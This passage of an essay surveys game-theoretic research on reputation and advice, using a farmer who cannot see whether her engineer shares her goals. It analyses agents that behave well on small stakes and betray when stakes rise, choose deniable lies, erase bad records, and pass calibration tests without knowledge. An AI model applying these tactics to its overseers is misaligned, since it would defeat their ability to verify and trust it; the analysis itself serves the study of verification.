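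Ignoring discounting, the board gets an average of about 4.2 over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the dull candidate. If it had known the able candidate's goals from the start, it would have averaged only 3.3, because it would have refused a candidate with other goals, and he would have had no reputation to protect. Salonen and Wiberg suggest that making a post attractive enough can keep able people with revolutionary aims quiet for a very long time, although their aims never change.

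### Good behaviour without shared goals

In all these cases, good behaviour depends on somebody being unsure what somebody else wants. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) contrasts this with another explanation, in which everybody knows what everybody wants and people behave well because they expect punishment if they don't.

Suppose the farmer is certain that the engineer is self-serving. She offers him a yearly fee, but will never hire him again if he betrays her. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fees from next year onwards are worth nine times one year's fee to him today. Betrayal would gain him 10, so any fee above 10/9, or about 1.11, is enough to stop him betraying her. If she pays 1.2, he serves her every year even though her trust in him is 0, and she keeps 8.8 of the 10 that each superior plan is worth.

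The arrangement works only while next year's fee matters enough to him. If he valued next year at only half of this year, the fee would have to be 10, and she would have nothing left. If both of them knew which year would be the last, he would betray her in that year. She would refuse to hire him then, which would leave him with nothing to lose in the year before, and the arrangement would collapse as it did for the chain store. She also can't carry out her threat if the betrayal puts her out of business.

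Even a high enough fee doesn't guarantee cooperation. If the engineer expected her to dismiss him next year whatever he did, he would betray her now, and if she expected this, she would be right not to hire him. Her refusal to hire and his readiness to betray also form an equilibrium. Mailath and Samuelson point out that in games of this kind, the game that remains after ten good years is identical to the one the players started with, so a good record doesn't by itself give either player a reason to cooperate.

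A small doubt about goals can rule out such pessimistic equilibria. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a firm chooses high or low effort for each of a long series of customers, who buy either a customised or a standard product. The customised product is worth 3 to a customer if the firm chose high effort and 0 if it chose low effort, while the standard product is worth 2 with high effort and 1 with low. A customer should therefore buy the customised product only if she thinks high effort is more likely than low. If everybody knows that the firm prefers low effort, every customer may buy the standard product forever.

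Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the firm is of a kind that always makes a high effort. Any customer who buys the standard product must have given high effort a chance of at most one half. If the firm makes a high effort for that customer, the probability that it is of this kind at least doubles. After six such customers, the probability is at least 64%, and no later customer has reason to buy the standard product. A patient firm can therefore earn customers' confidence by making a high effort for at most six customers who buy the standard product, and this holds in every equilibrium.

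The two explanations have different implications for the farmer who doesn't know her engineer's goals, because she can't use one arrangement both to control him and to learn about him. If the fee is high enough to make a self-serving engineer behave, a good year is equally likely with either kind of engineer, so after ten good years her trust is still 0.6. If she pays no more than his work costs him and the stakes stay constant, a self-serving engineer will betray her in the first year, so one good year shows that he isn't self-serving.

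With these numbers she should pay for control, because 8.8 a year is worth 88 to her in total, compared with 52 from testing him at full stake. But the fee protects her only at the stakes she set it for. Suppose after ten good years the district asks her to approve a barrier across the whole valley, with ten times as much to gain or lose. A self-serving engineer could gain 100 by betraying her, while all his future fees are worth 10.8 to him. Her trust is still 0.6, so by the old threshold she should refuse the barrier. It would be a serious mistake for her to treat the ten good years as evidence of what he wants.

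### A lie in the round that counts

Ettinger and Jehiel tested whether people make this mistake. Students in Paris played a version of Sobel's game over twenty rounds, in which the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. In each round the answer was 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the sender knew which. The sender reported one of the two, and the receiver chose any number from 0 to 1. The receiver earned 1 minus the squared distance between this number and the true answer, multiplied by the weight of the round. The receiver's best choice was therefore the probability they gave to the answer being 1. After each round, the receiver learned the true answer.

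Ten receivers faced ten senders, two of which were computer programs that always told the truth. The other eight were students who earned more the further the receiver was from the truth. The experimenters made these students lie in about half of the twenty rounds but let them choose when. Receivers knew how common the programs were and that human senders lied half the time on average, but in the main version they did not know how the human senders were paid.

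A sender can deceive receivers by telling the truth in the first four rounds and lying in the fifth. In equilibrium, only about 14% of human senders should do this, because if many did, receivers would become suspicious in the fifth round and the senders would gain little from having given four rounds of accurate advice. About 27% actually did it, so after four true reports, the fifth was slightly more likely to be false than true. Yet receivers who had seen no lie gave the fifth report, on average, about a 70% chance of being true.

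Senders who used the tactic earned 361 points over the first five rounds, while those who lied earlier earned 292. If everyone had played the equilibrium, both groups would have earned the same. Among receivers who had seen four true reports, 57% kept growing more trusting through the fifth round. Another 24% grew more trusting until the fourth round, then became cautious in the fifth. The cautious group earned 695 points over the five rounds, compared with 615 for the trusting group.

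Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by coarse reasoning. A coarse receiver knows that human senders lie half the time and assumes that they do so in every round, whatever the stakes. On that assumption, a human sender has one chance in sixteen of telling the truth four times running. After four true reports, the receiver's belief that the sender is a program should rise from 0.2 to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16) = 0.8

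The receiver then puts the probability of a lie in the fifth round at 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The receiver has updated correctly but wrongly assumes that a liar behaves the same way when the stakes change. A sender who understands this will build trust in the first four rounds and exploit it in the fifth.

If three quarters of the players on each side reason coarsely and the rest fully, the theory predicts that about 27% of senders will use the tactic, including a few coarse senders who lie at random and happen to follow the pattern. Ettinger and Jehiel chose the three-quarters share to fit the main results, so that match proves little, but the same share also fit the results fairly well when they changed the game. The equilibrium theory predicts that the tactic will become more common if the fifth round counts ten times as much, and less common if only one sender in ten is a program. In the experiment,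 its frequency was 19% with the heavier round and 25% with fewer programs, so neither change had the predicted effect.

Experience helped receivers resist the tactic. In the last two of five games, 30% of receivers who had already met a sender using it became cautious in the fifth round, compared with 3% of those who hadn't. When receivers knew that human senders gained from their errors, the tactic worked well in the first two games, but from the third game on it earned senders about as much as other tactics. Knowing the adviser's interests protected receivers only after they had played a few games, whereas the farmer may have only one valley to learn from.

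Coarse reasoning does not fully explain the results. When the game ended after the fifth round and senders could lie as often as they liked, only about 5% of them used the tactic, far fewer than both theories predict. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that senders may be less inclined to expect receivers to reason naively when the important round is also the last. If so, betrayal is a greater danger in the middle of a relationship, because neither side is thinking about how it will end.

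The receivers in the experiment knew that the fifth round counted most, an advantage the farmer lacks. The engineer may ask her to approve a small sluice that looks like another routine job, and he may be the only one who understands that whoever controls the sluice controls the water for the whole valley.

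## When concern for reputation spoils good advice

Sobel's model assumes that a friend always tells the truth. A real friend also wants to be believed in the future, so he has a reason to hide the truth whenever an enemy would say the same thing. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) let the friend choose what to say and found that he may stop giving any useful advice.

Morris imagines a social scientist who is not racist and has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. A racist would also advise against it, so if she gives her honest view, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her later advice on other policies. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is mistaken, even if she cares about her reputation only because it affects those later policies.

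### When a true warning costs trust

Suppose the farmer has built the loop, and each spring she must decide how far to open the sluice at its top. She should open it fully if a heavy flood is coming and keep it shut otherwise. The two cases are equally likely, and the engineer's forecast is right three times in four. He tells her "open" or "shut", and after the spring she sees which was right. A shared-goal engineer wants what is best for her, while a self-serving one always wants the sluice as far open as possible, to fill the millpond. Her loss is the square of the distance between her setting and the right one, so she should open the sluice by a fraction equal to the probability of a heavy flood.

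They do this for two springs. In the second, neither kind of engineer has any more reason to protect his reputation, so the shared-goal one reports his forecast and the self-serving one always says "open". If she hears "shut", she knows that he shares her goal, and opens the sluice only a quarter of the way in case his forecast is wrong. If she hears "open", she opens it 75% of the way if her trust is 1, 61% if it is 0.6, and 54% if it is 0.3. A shared-goal engineer wants her trust for her own sake, because without it he can't persuade her to open the sluice far enough when a flood is coming.

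In the first spring, her trust is 0.6. Suppose both kinds of engineer behave as they do in the second spring.

| Engineer says | What happens | Her trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Open" | Heavy flood | 0.53 |
| "Open" | No heavy flood | 0.27 |
| "Shut" | Either | 1 |

Even a correct warning lowers her trust, because the self-serving engineer would have given it too. If the engineer says "shut", her trust rises to 1, even if the field then floods.

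When a shared-goal engineer expects a flood, saying "open" instead of "shut" lowers the farmer's expected loss this spring by about 0.23. It also damages her trust in him, which raises her expected loss next spring by about 0.015. If the two springs matter equally to her, he should tell the truth. But suppose she is about to build a barn on the lower field, making the second decision more than fifteen times as important to her as the first, while the mill gains the same from the water in either spring. He then serves her better by saying "shut" and letting the field flood this spring.

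Once she expects this, the problem gets worse. She now learns less about the flood from "shut", so she reacts to it less, and saying it falsely does less harm. "Open" now comes mostly from self-serving engineers, so saying it loses an engineer more of her trust. The self-serving engineer also has less reason to say "open", because she no longer believes it. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the first piece of advice contains no information, so she opens the sluice halfway whatever she hears.

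This total loss is certain only when the present decision is unimportant relative to future ones, which limits the damage. But a farmer creates this condition when she starts an engineer on small questions to protect herself from betrayal. Morris finds no general rule for longer relationships, but he gives an example in which no informative equilibrium exists even when the shared-goal adviser is arbitrarily patient and the biased one arbitrarily impatient.

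The farmer can still benefit in two ways from remembering what the engineer said. It can make a self-serving engineer sometimes say "shut" when that is the right advice, and it helps her learn whether her engineer is self-serving or shares her goal. She gets both benefits if an engineer who shares her goal tells the truth despite his concern for his reputation. If that concern leaves her with no information in the first spring, she gets neither, and she would have done better to let a neighbour who knew nothing of the first spring make the second decision.

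The result also depends on the farmer knowing which answer a self-serving engineer prefers. In Sobel's model, the enemy wants the opposite of whatever is right, so neither answer is suspicious and a friend loses nothing by being honest. The problem can also disappear if the engineer's forecasts are always right, or if he can prove afterwards what he saw. If he forecast the flood from gauge readings that she can look up later, she can distrust anyone whose advice didn't match them. Morris's result applies to expert judgment that nobody can write down and check. It also requires that the farmer can't commit in advance, for instance to paying for accuracy or limiting how often the engineer may say "open".

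### The mechanic nobody visits

Morris's farmer listens to the engineer whether or not the engineer's advice is useful. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) study people who can choose not to consult an adviser. They show that the adviser's concern for his reputation can then destroy everything the two sides could have gained.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) models the adviser as a car mechanic. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Each motorist decides once whether to hire him, after seeing which repairs he did for earlier motorists but not whether their cars needed them. The right repair gives the motorist a payoff of u and the wrong one a payoff of −w, where w is larger than u. We can use u = 10 and w = 20. A well-meaning mechanic gets the same payoffs as his customers, so he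 has no motive to cheat them.

| What the mechanic does | Car needs an engine | Car needs a tune-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right repair | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always a new engine | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Always a tune-up | −20 | 10 | −5 |
| Always the wrong repair | −20 | −20 | −20 |

A motorist who drives past gets 0, and so does the mechanic. If everybody knew the mechanic was well-meaning, he could do the right repair every time, every motorist could come, and both would get 10 from each visit. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that he is a bad mechanic who replaces every engine.

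A motorist will come only if the chance that the mechanic does whatever repair the car needs is at least 1/3. Ely and colleagues give the general formula for this threshold, (w − u)/(w + u), in an earlier draft. As long as the well-meaning mechanic does the right repairs, he replaces half the engines he sees, while the bad one replaces all of them. Each new engine in an unbroken run therefore doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. These odds start at 1 to 9. After four new engines they are 16 to 9, and after five they are 32 to 9, a probability of 78%, so nobody will come.

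Suppose a well-meaning mechanic has replaced four engines in a row, and the fifth car needs one too. If he replaces it, he gets 10 now and never sees another customer. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 20 but proves he isn't the bad mechanic. If motorists then keep coming to him forever, their business is worth 90 to him at a discount factor of 0.9. He therefore does the tune-up, although it hurts both him and the customer.

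The fifth motorist can work this out. A bad mechanic will give her a new engine whatever her car needs, and a well-meaning one will give her a tune-up whatever it needs. Either way her visit is worth −5 on average, so she drives past. Four new engines in a row therefore end the mechanic's business, just as five would have. After three, a well-meaning mechanic is tempted to refuse a fourth, so the fourth motorist stays away as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, until even the first one drives past.

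The problem remains even if customers have less doubt about the mechanic. If the chance of a bad mechanic were one in a thousand, it would take eleven new engines in a row to drive everyone away instead of five, and the same argument would work backward from that point.

This story assumes that many motorists will go to a mechanic who has proved that he isn't bad. If they didn't, he would have less reason to refuse necessary replacements, and a few motorists might come. But the formal result doesn't depend on this assumption, because it covers every Nash equilibrium. Ely and colleagues report that the well-meaning mechanic's average payoff has an upper limit that falls to 0 as his discount factor approaches 1. Patience usually makes people behave better in repeated dealings, but here it makes the mechanic more willing to ruin a current customer's car for the sake of attracting future ones.

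### What makes a reputation harmful

A little doubt helped Kreps and Wilson's chain store, and it also helped the firm that won over its customers through high effort. Those customers saw the firm's effort even when they bought the standard product, so the firm could always improve its reputation. A mechanic can't improve his reputation when motorists drive past, because nobody sees what he would have done to their cars.

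Ely and colleagues generalise from this example. Customers must be free to stay away, and anything the adviser could do to attract them must risk producing evidence, such as new engines, that points to a bad adviser. He must also have some unhelpful way of making that evidence rarer, as the mechanic does with needless tune-ups. Finally, customers must not think it too likely that he always does the right repair without regard for his reputation, or they would come anyway. Such mechanics can outnumber bad ones without saving the market, provided that both are rare.

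Ely and colleagues show that the market still closes even if later motorists can see how earlier repairs turned out, as long as their information is not perfectly accurate. They suggest that the same model describes doctors, stockbrokers, and countries deciding whether to turn to the International Monetary Fund.

It also applies to an engineer who advises each farmer in the district once, if the farmers hear what he has recommended to others. Suppose half of the farms need a loop and the other half need only a ditch, and an engineer with a share in the mill recommends a loop to everyone. Farmers can dig ditches without him, so he is worth consulting only if he sometimes recommends loops. But every loop he recommends is evidence that he has a share in the mill. After a run of farms that needed loops, an engineer who shares the farmers' goal will recommend a ditch to the next farmer even if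 that farm needs a loop, and farmers who expect this won't consult him.

The recognition problem therefore fits these conditions closely. People consult an adviser for his superior plans, but proposing those plans damages his reputation when they look self-serving. An engineer can escape this problem if he has a useful plan that no self-serving engineer would propose. The pond that the farmer could check for herself might be one. If he can attract farmers with ponds alone, the theorem no longer applies and he stays in business, but he has a reason not to propose the loops.

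Garages do stay open, so some of the conditions must often not hold in practice. For example, many customers come back. But the well-meaning mechanic can face the same temptation even when the market doesn't collapse. In Chung and Harbaugh's study, unbiased consultants gave in to a similar temptation when they had only a single sale to lose.

### Wanting to look clever

An engineer may care more about seeming skilled than about seeming loyal. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that this concern usually doesn't make him honest, even though saying what he has found might seem the best way to look accurate.

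Suppose half of all engineers judge correctly 60% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, and none of them knows which half he belongs to. On average, an engineer's judgment is right 75% of the time. The engineer advising the farmer has no stake in the mill and doesn't care what she builds. He only wants her to think he is skilled once she finds out whether he was right. Before he speaks, they both think it 80% likely that her field needs only a ditch.

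His survey points to a loop. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a ditch is enough falls from 80% to 57%, so a ditch is still the better guess. If the farmer takes his report at face value, her estimate of the chance that he is skilled will rise from 50% to 60% if he is right and fall to 20% if he is wrong. He therefore says "ditch". He would have said the same if his survey had pointed to a ditch, so she learns nothing from his advice. She would have liked to know that the chance of needing a loop had risen from 20% to 43%, especially if a flood would cost her far more than an unnecessary loop.

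In this example, the engineer reports honestly only if neither answer is more than 75% likely beforehand, that is, if the farmer's prior opinion is no more reliable than the engineer's judgment. With a continuous range of findings, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is impossible except in specially balanced cases. Experts can still communicate, but only in broad categories. In the paper's main examples, they shade their reports towards what people already expect, because an extreme report suggests poor information.

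This resembles Crawford and Sobel's result about vague words, except that the engineer doesn't want the farmer to do anything in particular. The engineer differs from Prendergast's yes-man, who tries to find out what his supervisor privately thinks, because he has the same prior information as the farmer and gives the likelier answer.

Hiring several experts doesn't remove the incentive. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that each expert behaves as he would alone if the experts' findings are independent given the truth and each wants to maximise his expected reputation, even one judged relative to the others. Experts who know their own ability are less inclined to conform, because the able ones have more reason to hold unusual views. If the farmer expects them to report their overall opinion rather than their raw findings, they may exaggerate instead of conforming.

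A superior plan will often seem unlikely to be right before the farmer hears the case for it. This gives an engineer who wants to look clever a reason to keep it to himself, even if nobody could suspect him of working for the mill. Concern for reputation can also push experts away from the conventional answer. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) finds circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the suspicious position for the sake of their reputation.

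### What the farmer can learn from lies

Advisers can be more honest when they care about looking both skilled and unbiased. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) studies advisers who may be skilled or unskilled and, independently, biased or unbiased. Being right makes an adviser look skilled, so even a biased one may tell the truth. The paper shows that if there is any doubt about ability, advisers who care enough about their reputations can always convey some information. Morris's result that all information is lost therefore depends on bias being the only thing in doubt.

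But if biased and unbiased advisers both tell the truth, they give the same advice equally often. The farmer learns how skilled her engineer is but not whether he is biased. The fee that made even self-serving engineers behave well had the same drawback. She may therefore be better off in the long run if biased engineers sometimes lie.

Suppose the engineer advises her on one drainage scheme this year and another next year. Each scheme is equally likely to gain her 10 or lose her 10, and rejecting it gives her 0. Of the available engineers, 90% are skilled and judge schemes correctly 95% of the time, while the rest can only guess. Among skilled and unskilled engineers alike, 60% are unbiased and the others want every scheme to go ahead. After the first year she sees whether the advice was right. She keeps the engineer if it was, and otherwise hires another from the same pool. In the second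 year, biased engineers recommend the scheme whatever they find.

| In the first year, biased engineers | Her average gain, first year | Her trust in an engineer she keeps | Her average gain, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 4.05 | 0.60 | 2.54 |
| Always recommend the scheme | 2.43 | 0.73 | 2.93 |

When biased engineers lie, they are wrong half the time, so she dismisses more of them. She loses 1.62 in the first year and gains 0.39 in the second, so she is worse off overall unless the second scheme is more than about four times as large as the first. Pavesi and Scotti find that such lies improve the choice of future advisers when most advisers are likely to be skilled. When skill is seriously in doubt, she needs honest reports to measure it.

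Lies by unbiased advisers are less useful. Suppose they misreport to prove their integrity, biased advisers tell the truth, and the decision-maker keeps whoever turns out right. She never ends up with better advisers than if everyone had been honest. Pavesi and Scotti find one case in which such lies can help. A patient decides to follow her doctor's advice today, but to leave him if he recommends a treatment from which a biased doctor would profit. An unbiased doctor then never recommends it, even when she needs it. A biased one sometimes does, because he would rather have the money now than keep the patient. She gets worse advice today but learns something about whom she can trust. If her later illnesses are likely to be more serious, this can be better for her than honesty from both doctors.

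### Staying for the long run

Each motorist came only once, so none would put up with a bad repair to find out what the mechanic was like when only later motorists would benefit. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses can be avoided when every party has long-run objectives.

Suppose one taxi owner brings all the cars, and the mechanic has just replaced four engines in a row. There is a 36% chance that he is well-meaning. Even if she expects the worst of him, that he will do a needless tune-up to clear his name, her next visit loses 5 on average, but a tune-up will prove that he isn't bad. Honest service from then on would be worth 90 to her at a discount factor of 0.9, so the visit is worth −5 + 0.36 × 90, or about 27, and she will go. Since one more new engine won't drive her away, the mechanic has much less reason to refuse a necessary one.

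A farmer who needs an engineer every year has an advantage over a district where everyone asks once. But Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, show that two long-lived parties can still destroy their relationship when the adviser has to prove his ability. The danger here is that the adviser will be too bold. One of their examples is a scientist at a drug company who wants to seem innovative, so he recommends an expensive trial that will almost certainly fail.

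In the model, a capable agent sometimes has a good idea, sometimes a risky one, and sometimes none, while an incapable agent never has any. The principal pays for each period she tries the agent. He wants her to keep trying him for as long as possible and bears none of the cost of failure. Only a capable agent can produce a success, so a single success proves his ability.

Suppose the farmer pays an engineer a retainer of 1 a year. In any year, a capable engineer has a sound plan with probability 0.2 and a long shot with probability 0.4. The sound plan always works, and the long shot works one time in ten. She gains 10 from a success and loses 20 from a failure. If she knew he was capable and he used only sound plans, she would gain 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 a year, which is worth 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9.

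If she doubts his ability, he needs a success to keep his job, and he will try the long shots as well. Suppose she gives him one year to prove himself, and a success leads to the ideal relationship afterwards, worth a further 9 to her. A capable engineer is then worth

0.2 × 19 + 0.4 × (0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 20) ≈ −2.6

before she has even paid the retainer. So she would lose by trying him even if she were 99% sure that he was capable. If he could be relied on to use only sound plans, she would gladly try him at 60%.

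Deb and colleagues prove that she can't control him with the promise of future work. If she would lose by such a trial, and an engineer who has proved himself can expect at least some further work, the only equilibrium is one in which she never hires him. The slightest doubt about his ability can therefore reduce what she gets from 10 to 0, however patient he is. One way to see why is that he has nothing to lose by gambling on the last chance she is willing to give him, so she won't offer it, and the chance before it becomes the last.

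They can restore the relationship by agreeing to end it just when she has learned that he is good. If the engineer must leave after a fixed term however well he does, a success can't prolong his employment, so he has no reason to gamble for one. With the numbers above and a 60% chance that he is capable, hiring him for a single year is worth 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 0.2 to her. That is very little compared with 10, but better than never hiring anyone. Deb and colleagues argue that term limits can improve policy for the same reason, since even politicians who have proved themselves must leave office.

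The farmer would find such an agreement hard to keep. An engineer who has just succeeded is worth far more to her than a stranger, and she will want to hire him again. If he expects her to give in, he will try the long shots after all.

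## What a track record can prove

In Deb and colleagues' model, one success proves the engineer's ability, because an incapable engineer could never produce one. Most results prove much less, since a good loop can fail in a freak flood and a bad one can look sound through several mild springs. The farmer therefore needs many results to tell the two kinds of engineer apart, and more if their plans turn out similarly.

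### How fast evidence accumulates

Suppose 80% of plans succeed when the engineer shares the farmer's goal, and 60% succeed when the engineer is self-serving. The farmer's trust of 0.6 means the odds that her engineer shares her goal are 6 to 4, or 1.5. Each success multiplies these odds by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. Each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2, so one failure outweighs two successes.

She wants her trust to reach 0.99 before she approves the barrier across the valley, because a betrayal there would cost her ninety-nine times what a good barrier would gain her. That means odds of 99, which is 66 times her present odds. If the engineer shares her goal, four of every five plans succeed on average, and five such plans multiply the odds by

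(4/3)⁴ × 1/2 ≈ 1.58

At this rate she needs about 46 plans. If she commissions one a year, she will wait 46 years.

| Success rate of self-serving engineers' plans | Plans needed to raise trust from 0.6 to 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 |
| 40% | 13 |
| 60% | 46 |
| 70% | 163 |
| 75% | about 600 |
| 79% | about 14,000 |
| 80% | no number is enough |

Halving the difference between the two success rates roughly quadruples the number of plans she needs. In the last row, the self-serving engineer imitates the other perfectly, so his results are no evidence of what he wants.

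The table also shows what happens when she fails to recognise harm. Suppose self-serving engineers' plans succeed 60% of the time, but she misses half of their extra failures, for example because the loop slowly fouls her well and she blames the cows. These plans then seem to succeed 70% of the time, and she needs 163 of them instead of 46. If she notices none of the extra failures, the last row applies.

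The wait is even longer when tests are rare or harm is slow to appear. If only a heavy flood can test a loop, and one comes every five years, 46 informative results take 230 years. If harm takes ten years to appear, an engineer who does one job a year can betray her ten times before she discovers the first betrayal.

She can save time by pooling her results with her neighbours', since 46 farms can produce as many results in one year as hers would in 46. But this works only if the engineer treats them all alike. An engineer with a share in the mill has no reason to betray a farmer whose land is nowhere near it, so the satisfaction of 45 clients across the valley is little evidence of how he will treat a farm beside the millpond.

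### Three hundred harmless rounds

Suppose the farmer only wants to know how likely the engineer is to seriously harm her, and he has advised her 300 times without doing so. If each round of advice had carried a 1% risk, the chance of no serious harm in 300 rounds would have been 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher risk would have made this record even less likely, so she can rule out a risk above about 1% per round with 95% confidence.

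The true risk may be 0, but she can't conclude that from the record. If it is 1%, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster in the next hundred rounds. She would need about 30,000 harmless rounds to bring the upper bound on the risk down to one in 10,000. Whether 1% is low enough depends on what she could lose. If she would gain 10 from a good plan, a 1% risk is worth taking only when she would lose less than 990 in a disaster.

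This assumes that the next round resembles the earlier ones. If the engineer is waiting for the stakes to rise, he is certain to produce 300 harmless rounds, so they give no bound on what he will do when the barrier comes up. The calculation is much better suited to accidents, which aren't deliberately timed.

### Lies that pass for mistakes

In Sobel's model, the adviser always knows the truth, so one lie exposes him as an enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers whose private information is unreliable. It shows that an insider can then repeatedly manipulate share prices with misleading announcements without the public ever becoming certain that he is dishonest.

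The same thing can happen with the sluice. An honest engineer's flood forecasts are right 75% of the time. Suppose a self-serving engineer reports the opposite of his forecast 20% of the time, when it suits the mill, so his reports to the farmer are right 65% of the time. If she knows these rates, a wrong report lowers her confidence that he is honest only from 0.6 to about 0.52, because honest engineers are often wrong too. A quarter of a self-serving engineer's lies turn out to be right, and each of those raises her confidence in him. On average, she needs about 200 reports from him to become 99% sure that he is self-serving, and by then he has told about 40 lies.

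Benabou and Laroque conclude that when the public can't easily verify whether insiders are truthful, it may be necessary to restrict their trading. For the farmer, the equivalent is to hire only engineers who have no share in the mill. If she can find out who owns the mill, this removes the motive without her having to wait for 200 forecasts.

### Why a good name wears away

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, ask how long a self-serving player can keep a good reputation when others see only noisy signs of what he does. In their model, he faces a long series of customers who think he may be the type that always behaves well, but he behaves well only when it benefits him. They prove that customers will almost surely learn his type eventually, unless good conduct would be an equilibrium even in a single meeting with a customer who knew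 his type.

A self-serving engineer must cheat the farmer at least some of the time. If he always served her exactly as well as a shared-goal engineer would, she could learn nothing about his goals from a flooded field, and her trust would not fall. But then he could cheat without losing her trust, and he would. His cheating makes his results slightly worse than a shared-goal engineer's, and she can detect the difference in a long enough record. This simplified argument assumes that the farmer and the engineer base their decisions only on her current trust, but the theorem covers every Nash equilibrium.

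A strong reputation also protects an agent who commits small betrayals. In the example with success rates of 80% and 60%, one failure lowers the farmer's trust in the engineer only from 0.99 to 0.98, so he loses almost nothing by cutting one corner. But if he keeps reasoning this way, the failures add up until she knows he is self-serving. If she could see his conduct perfectly, the first cut corner would expose him, and fear of exposure could keep him honest forever.

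Cripps and colleagues note that the adviser also eventually reveals himself in a much similar game that Benabou and Laroque studied. The two findings are compatible because some doubt remains after any finite number of noisy results, but it shrinks towards zero as results accumulate.

A reputation that can't last may still be worth a lot at the start. Measured from then, a patient player can earn nearly as much as if he could commit himself to good conduct. As Cripps and colleagues point out, customers may therefore care whether they deal with him early or late. A farmer who hires an engineer for a reputation built forty years ago may be hiring him just as he starts to use it up.

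They suggest that reputations can last if something keeps renewing doubt about the player's type, such as a chance that it changes. If the engineer's firm might be sold at any time, its past successes are never conclusive evidence of what the present owner wants, so he has to keep proving himself.

### Choosing lies that leave no trace

An adviser who fears for his reputation can stop lying or choose lies that no outcome will contradict. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2019) tested which option people choose in an experiment with 579 participants in Lyon.

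In each round, a project manager saw three cards. Each had an even chance of showing a star, which stood for a successful project. He told an investor how many stars he had, truthfully or not, and she decided whether to invest her 100 tokens. The computer then drew one of the three cards and showed it to both of them. If she had invested, she received 300 tokens for a star and 30 for a blank card. The manager earned 200 more tokens if she invested, whichever card was drawn.

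A manager with no stars who announces three will certainly be caught, because all his cards are blank. If he announces two, he is safe, because either kind of card fits that claim. In one version of the game, managers met a random investor in each of the 27 rounds, and in another they kept the same investor throughout. The last two columns of the table show how often managers told each lie when their cards made it possible.

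| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | New investor each round | Same investor throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars, with none | 100% | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| Three stars, with one | 67% | 25.6% | 2.5% |
| Three stars, with two | 33% | 34.6% | 16.3% |
| One or two stars, with fewer | 0% | 43.4% | 45.5% |

Reputation nearly eliminated lies that were likely to be exposed but had no effect on deniable ones. Managers had good reason to avoid exposure. After catching a lie, investors who kept the same manager invested in the next round only 16% of the time, compared with 58% when they had caught none.

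On average, investors earned about the same with a fixed manager (154.9 tokens) as with changing ones (154.7). Honest announcements would have brought them about 165. They earned the most, 180.1 tokens, when the same two managers competed for their money throughout, because they could punish one manager by moving to the other. The competing managers did not lie less, though, and honesty would have raised those investors' earnings to about 201.

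A lie that can't be detected from any single card can still show up in the average over many cards. An honest announcement of two stars should come true 67% of the time. Based on the rates that Tergiman and Villeval report for fixed pairs, we calculate that two-star announcements actually came true about 52% of the time. But an investor heard only about fourteen of them, so on average between seven and eight came true, instead of the between nine and ten expected if all were honest. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. The engineer's equivalent announcement is "this should work in most years", which the farmer will hear far fewer than fourteen times.

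### Records with the failures missing

The example so far assumes that the farmer sees every result. If the engineer instead shows her three satisfied clients out of ten, she learns almost nothing because he chose them, just as he chose the test pits.

*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) studies what happens when a seller can erase parts of his record, for example by paying an unhappy customer to delete a review. An honest seller always supplies good products and never erases anything. An opportunistic seller can supply a bad product and erase the evidence, and erasing costs him less than supplying a good product. Customers see what remains on the record, but they don't know how much is missing or how long the seller has been in business.

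Customers still trust a seller more the longer his good record is, because he can erase bad sales but can't invent good ones. Yet in every equilibrium, a patient opportunist who expects a long career earns hardly more than he would if customers knew he was an opportunist, even if they think opportunists are rare.

An opportunist can always keep his present standing by cheating and erasing the evidence, so he will supply a good product only if one more good entry raises his future earnings enough. A perfect reputation must therefore take little time to build, or the early entries would not be worth earning. But a short clean record is suspicious, because it could belong to a young honest seller or to an old opportunist who has erased most of his history. The longer sellers stay in business, the more old opportunists there are among the short records, and the longer an honest seller needs to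 stand out from them. When standing out takes longer than an opportunist would find worthwhile, he usually reveals himself at the start.

Customers lose little from erasing in this model, since they are about as well off as if they had known each seller's type. The theory also fits some evidence from online markets. Pei cites research showing that more than 99% of eBay reviews were positive, although far more customers were dissatisfied than the reviews indicated.

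The farmer can protect herself by finding out how many jobs the engineer has done. If the district requires a permit for every stream diversion, she can get the full list from the permits and choose which clients to visit.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

She could also ask the engineer for forecasts and score them. A common test is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it floods 70% of the times he gives a 70% chance of a flood, and likewise for every other probability he uses.

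An ignorant forecaster can easily pass this test when the weather follows a stable pattern. If floods come in half of all springs, he only has to say 50% every year. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that he can pass in the long run without any pattern, even if an opponent who knows his method chooses the weather each spring to make him fail. He needs only his past forecasts, their outcomes and random numbers that the opponent can't predict.

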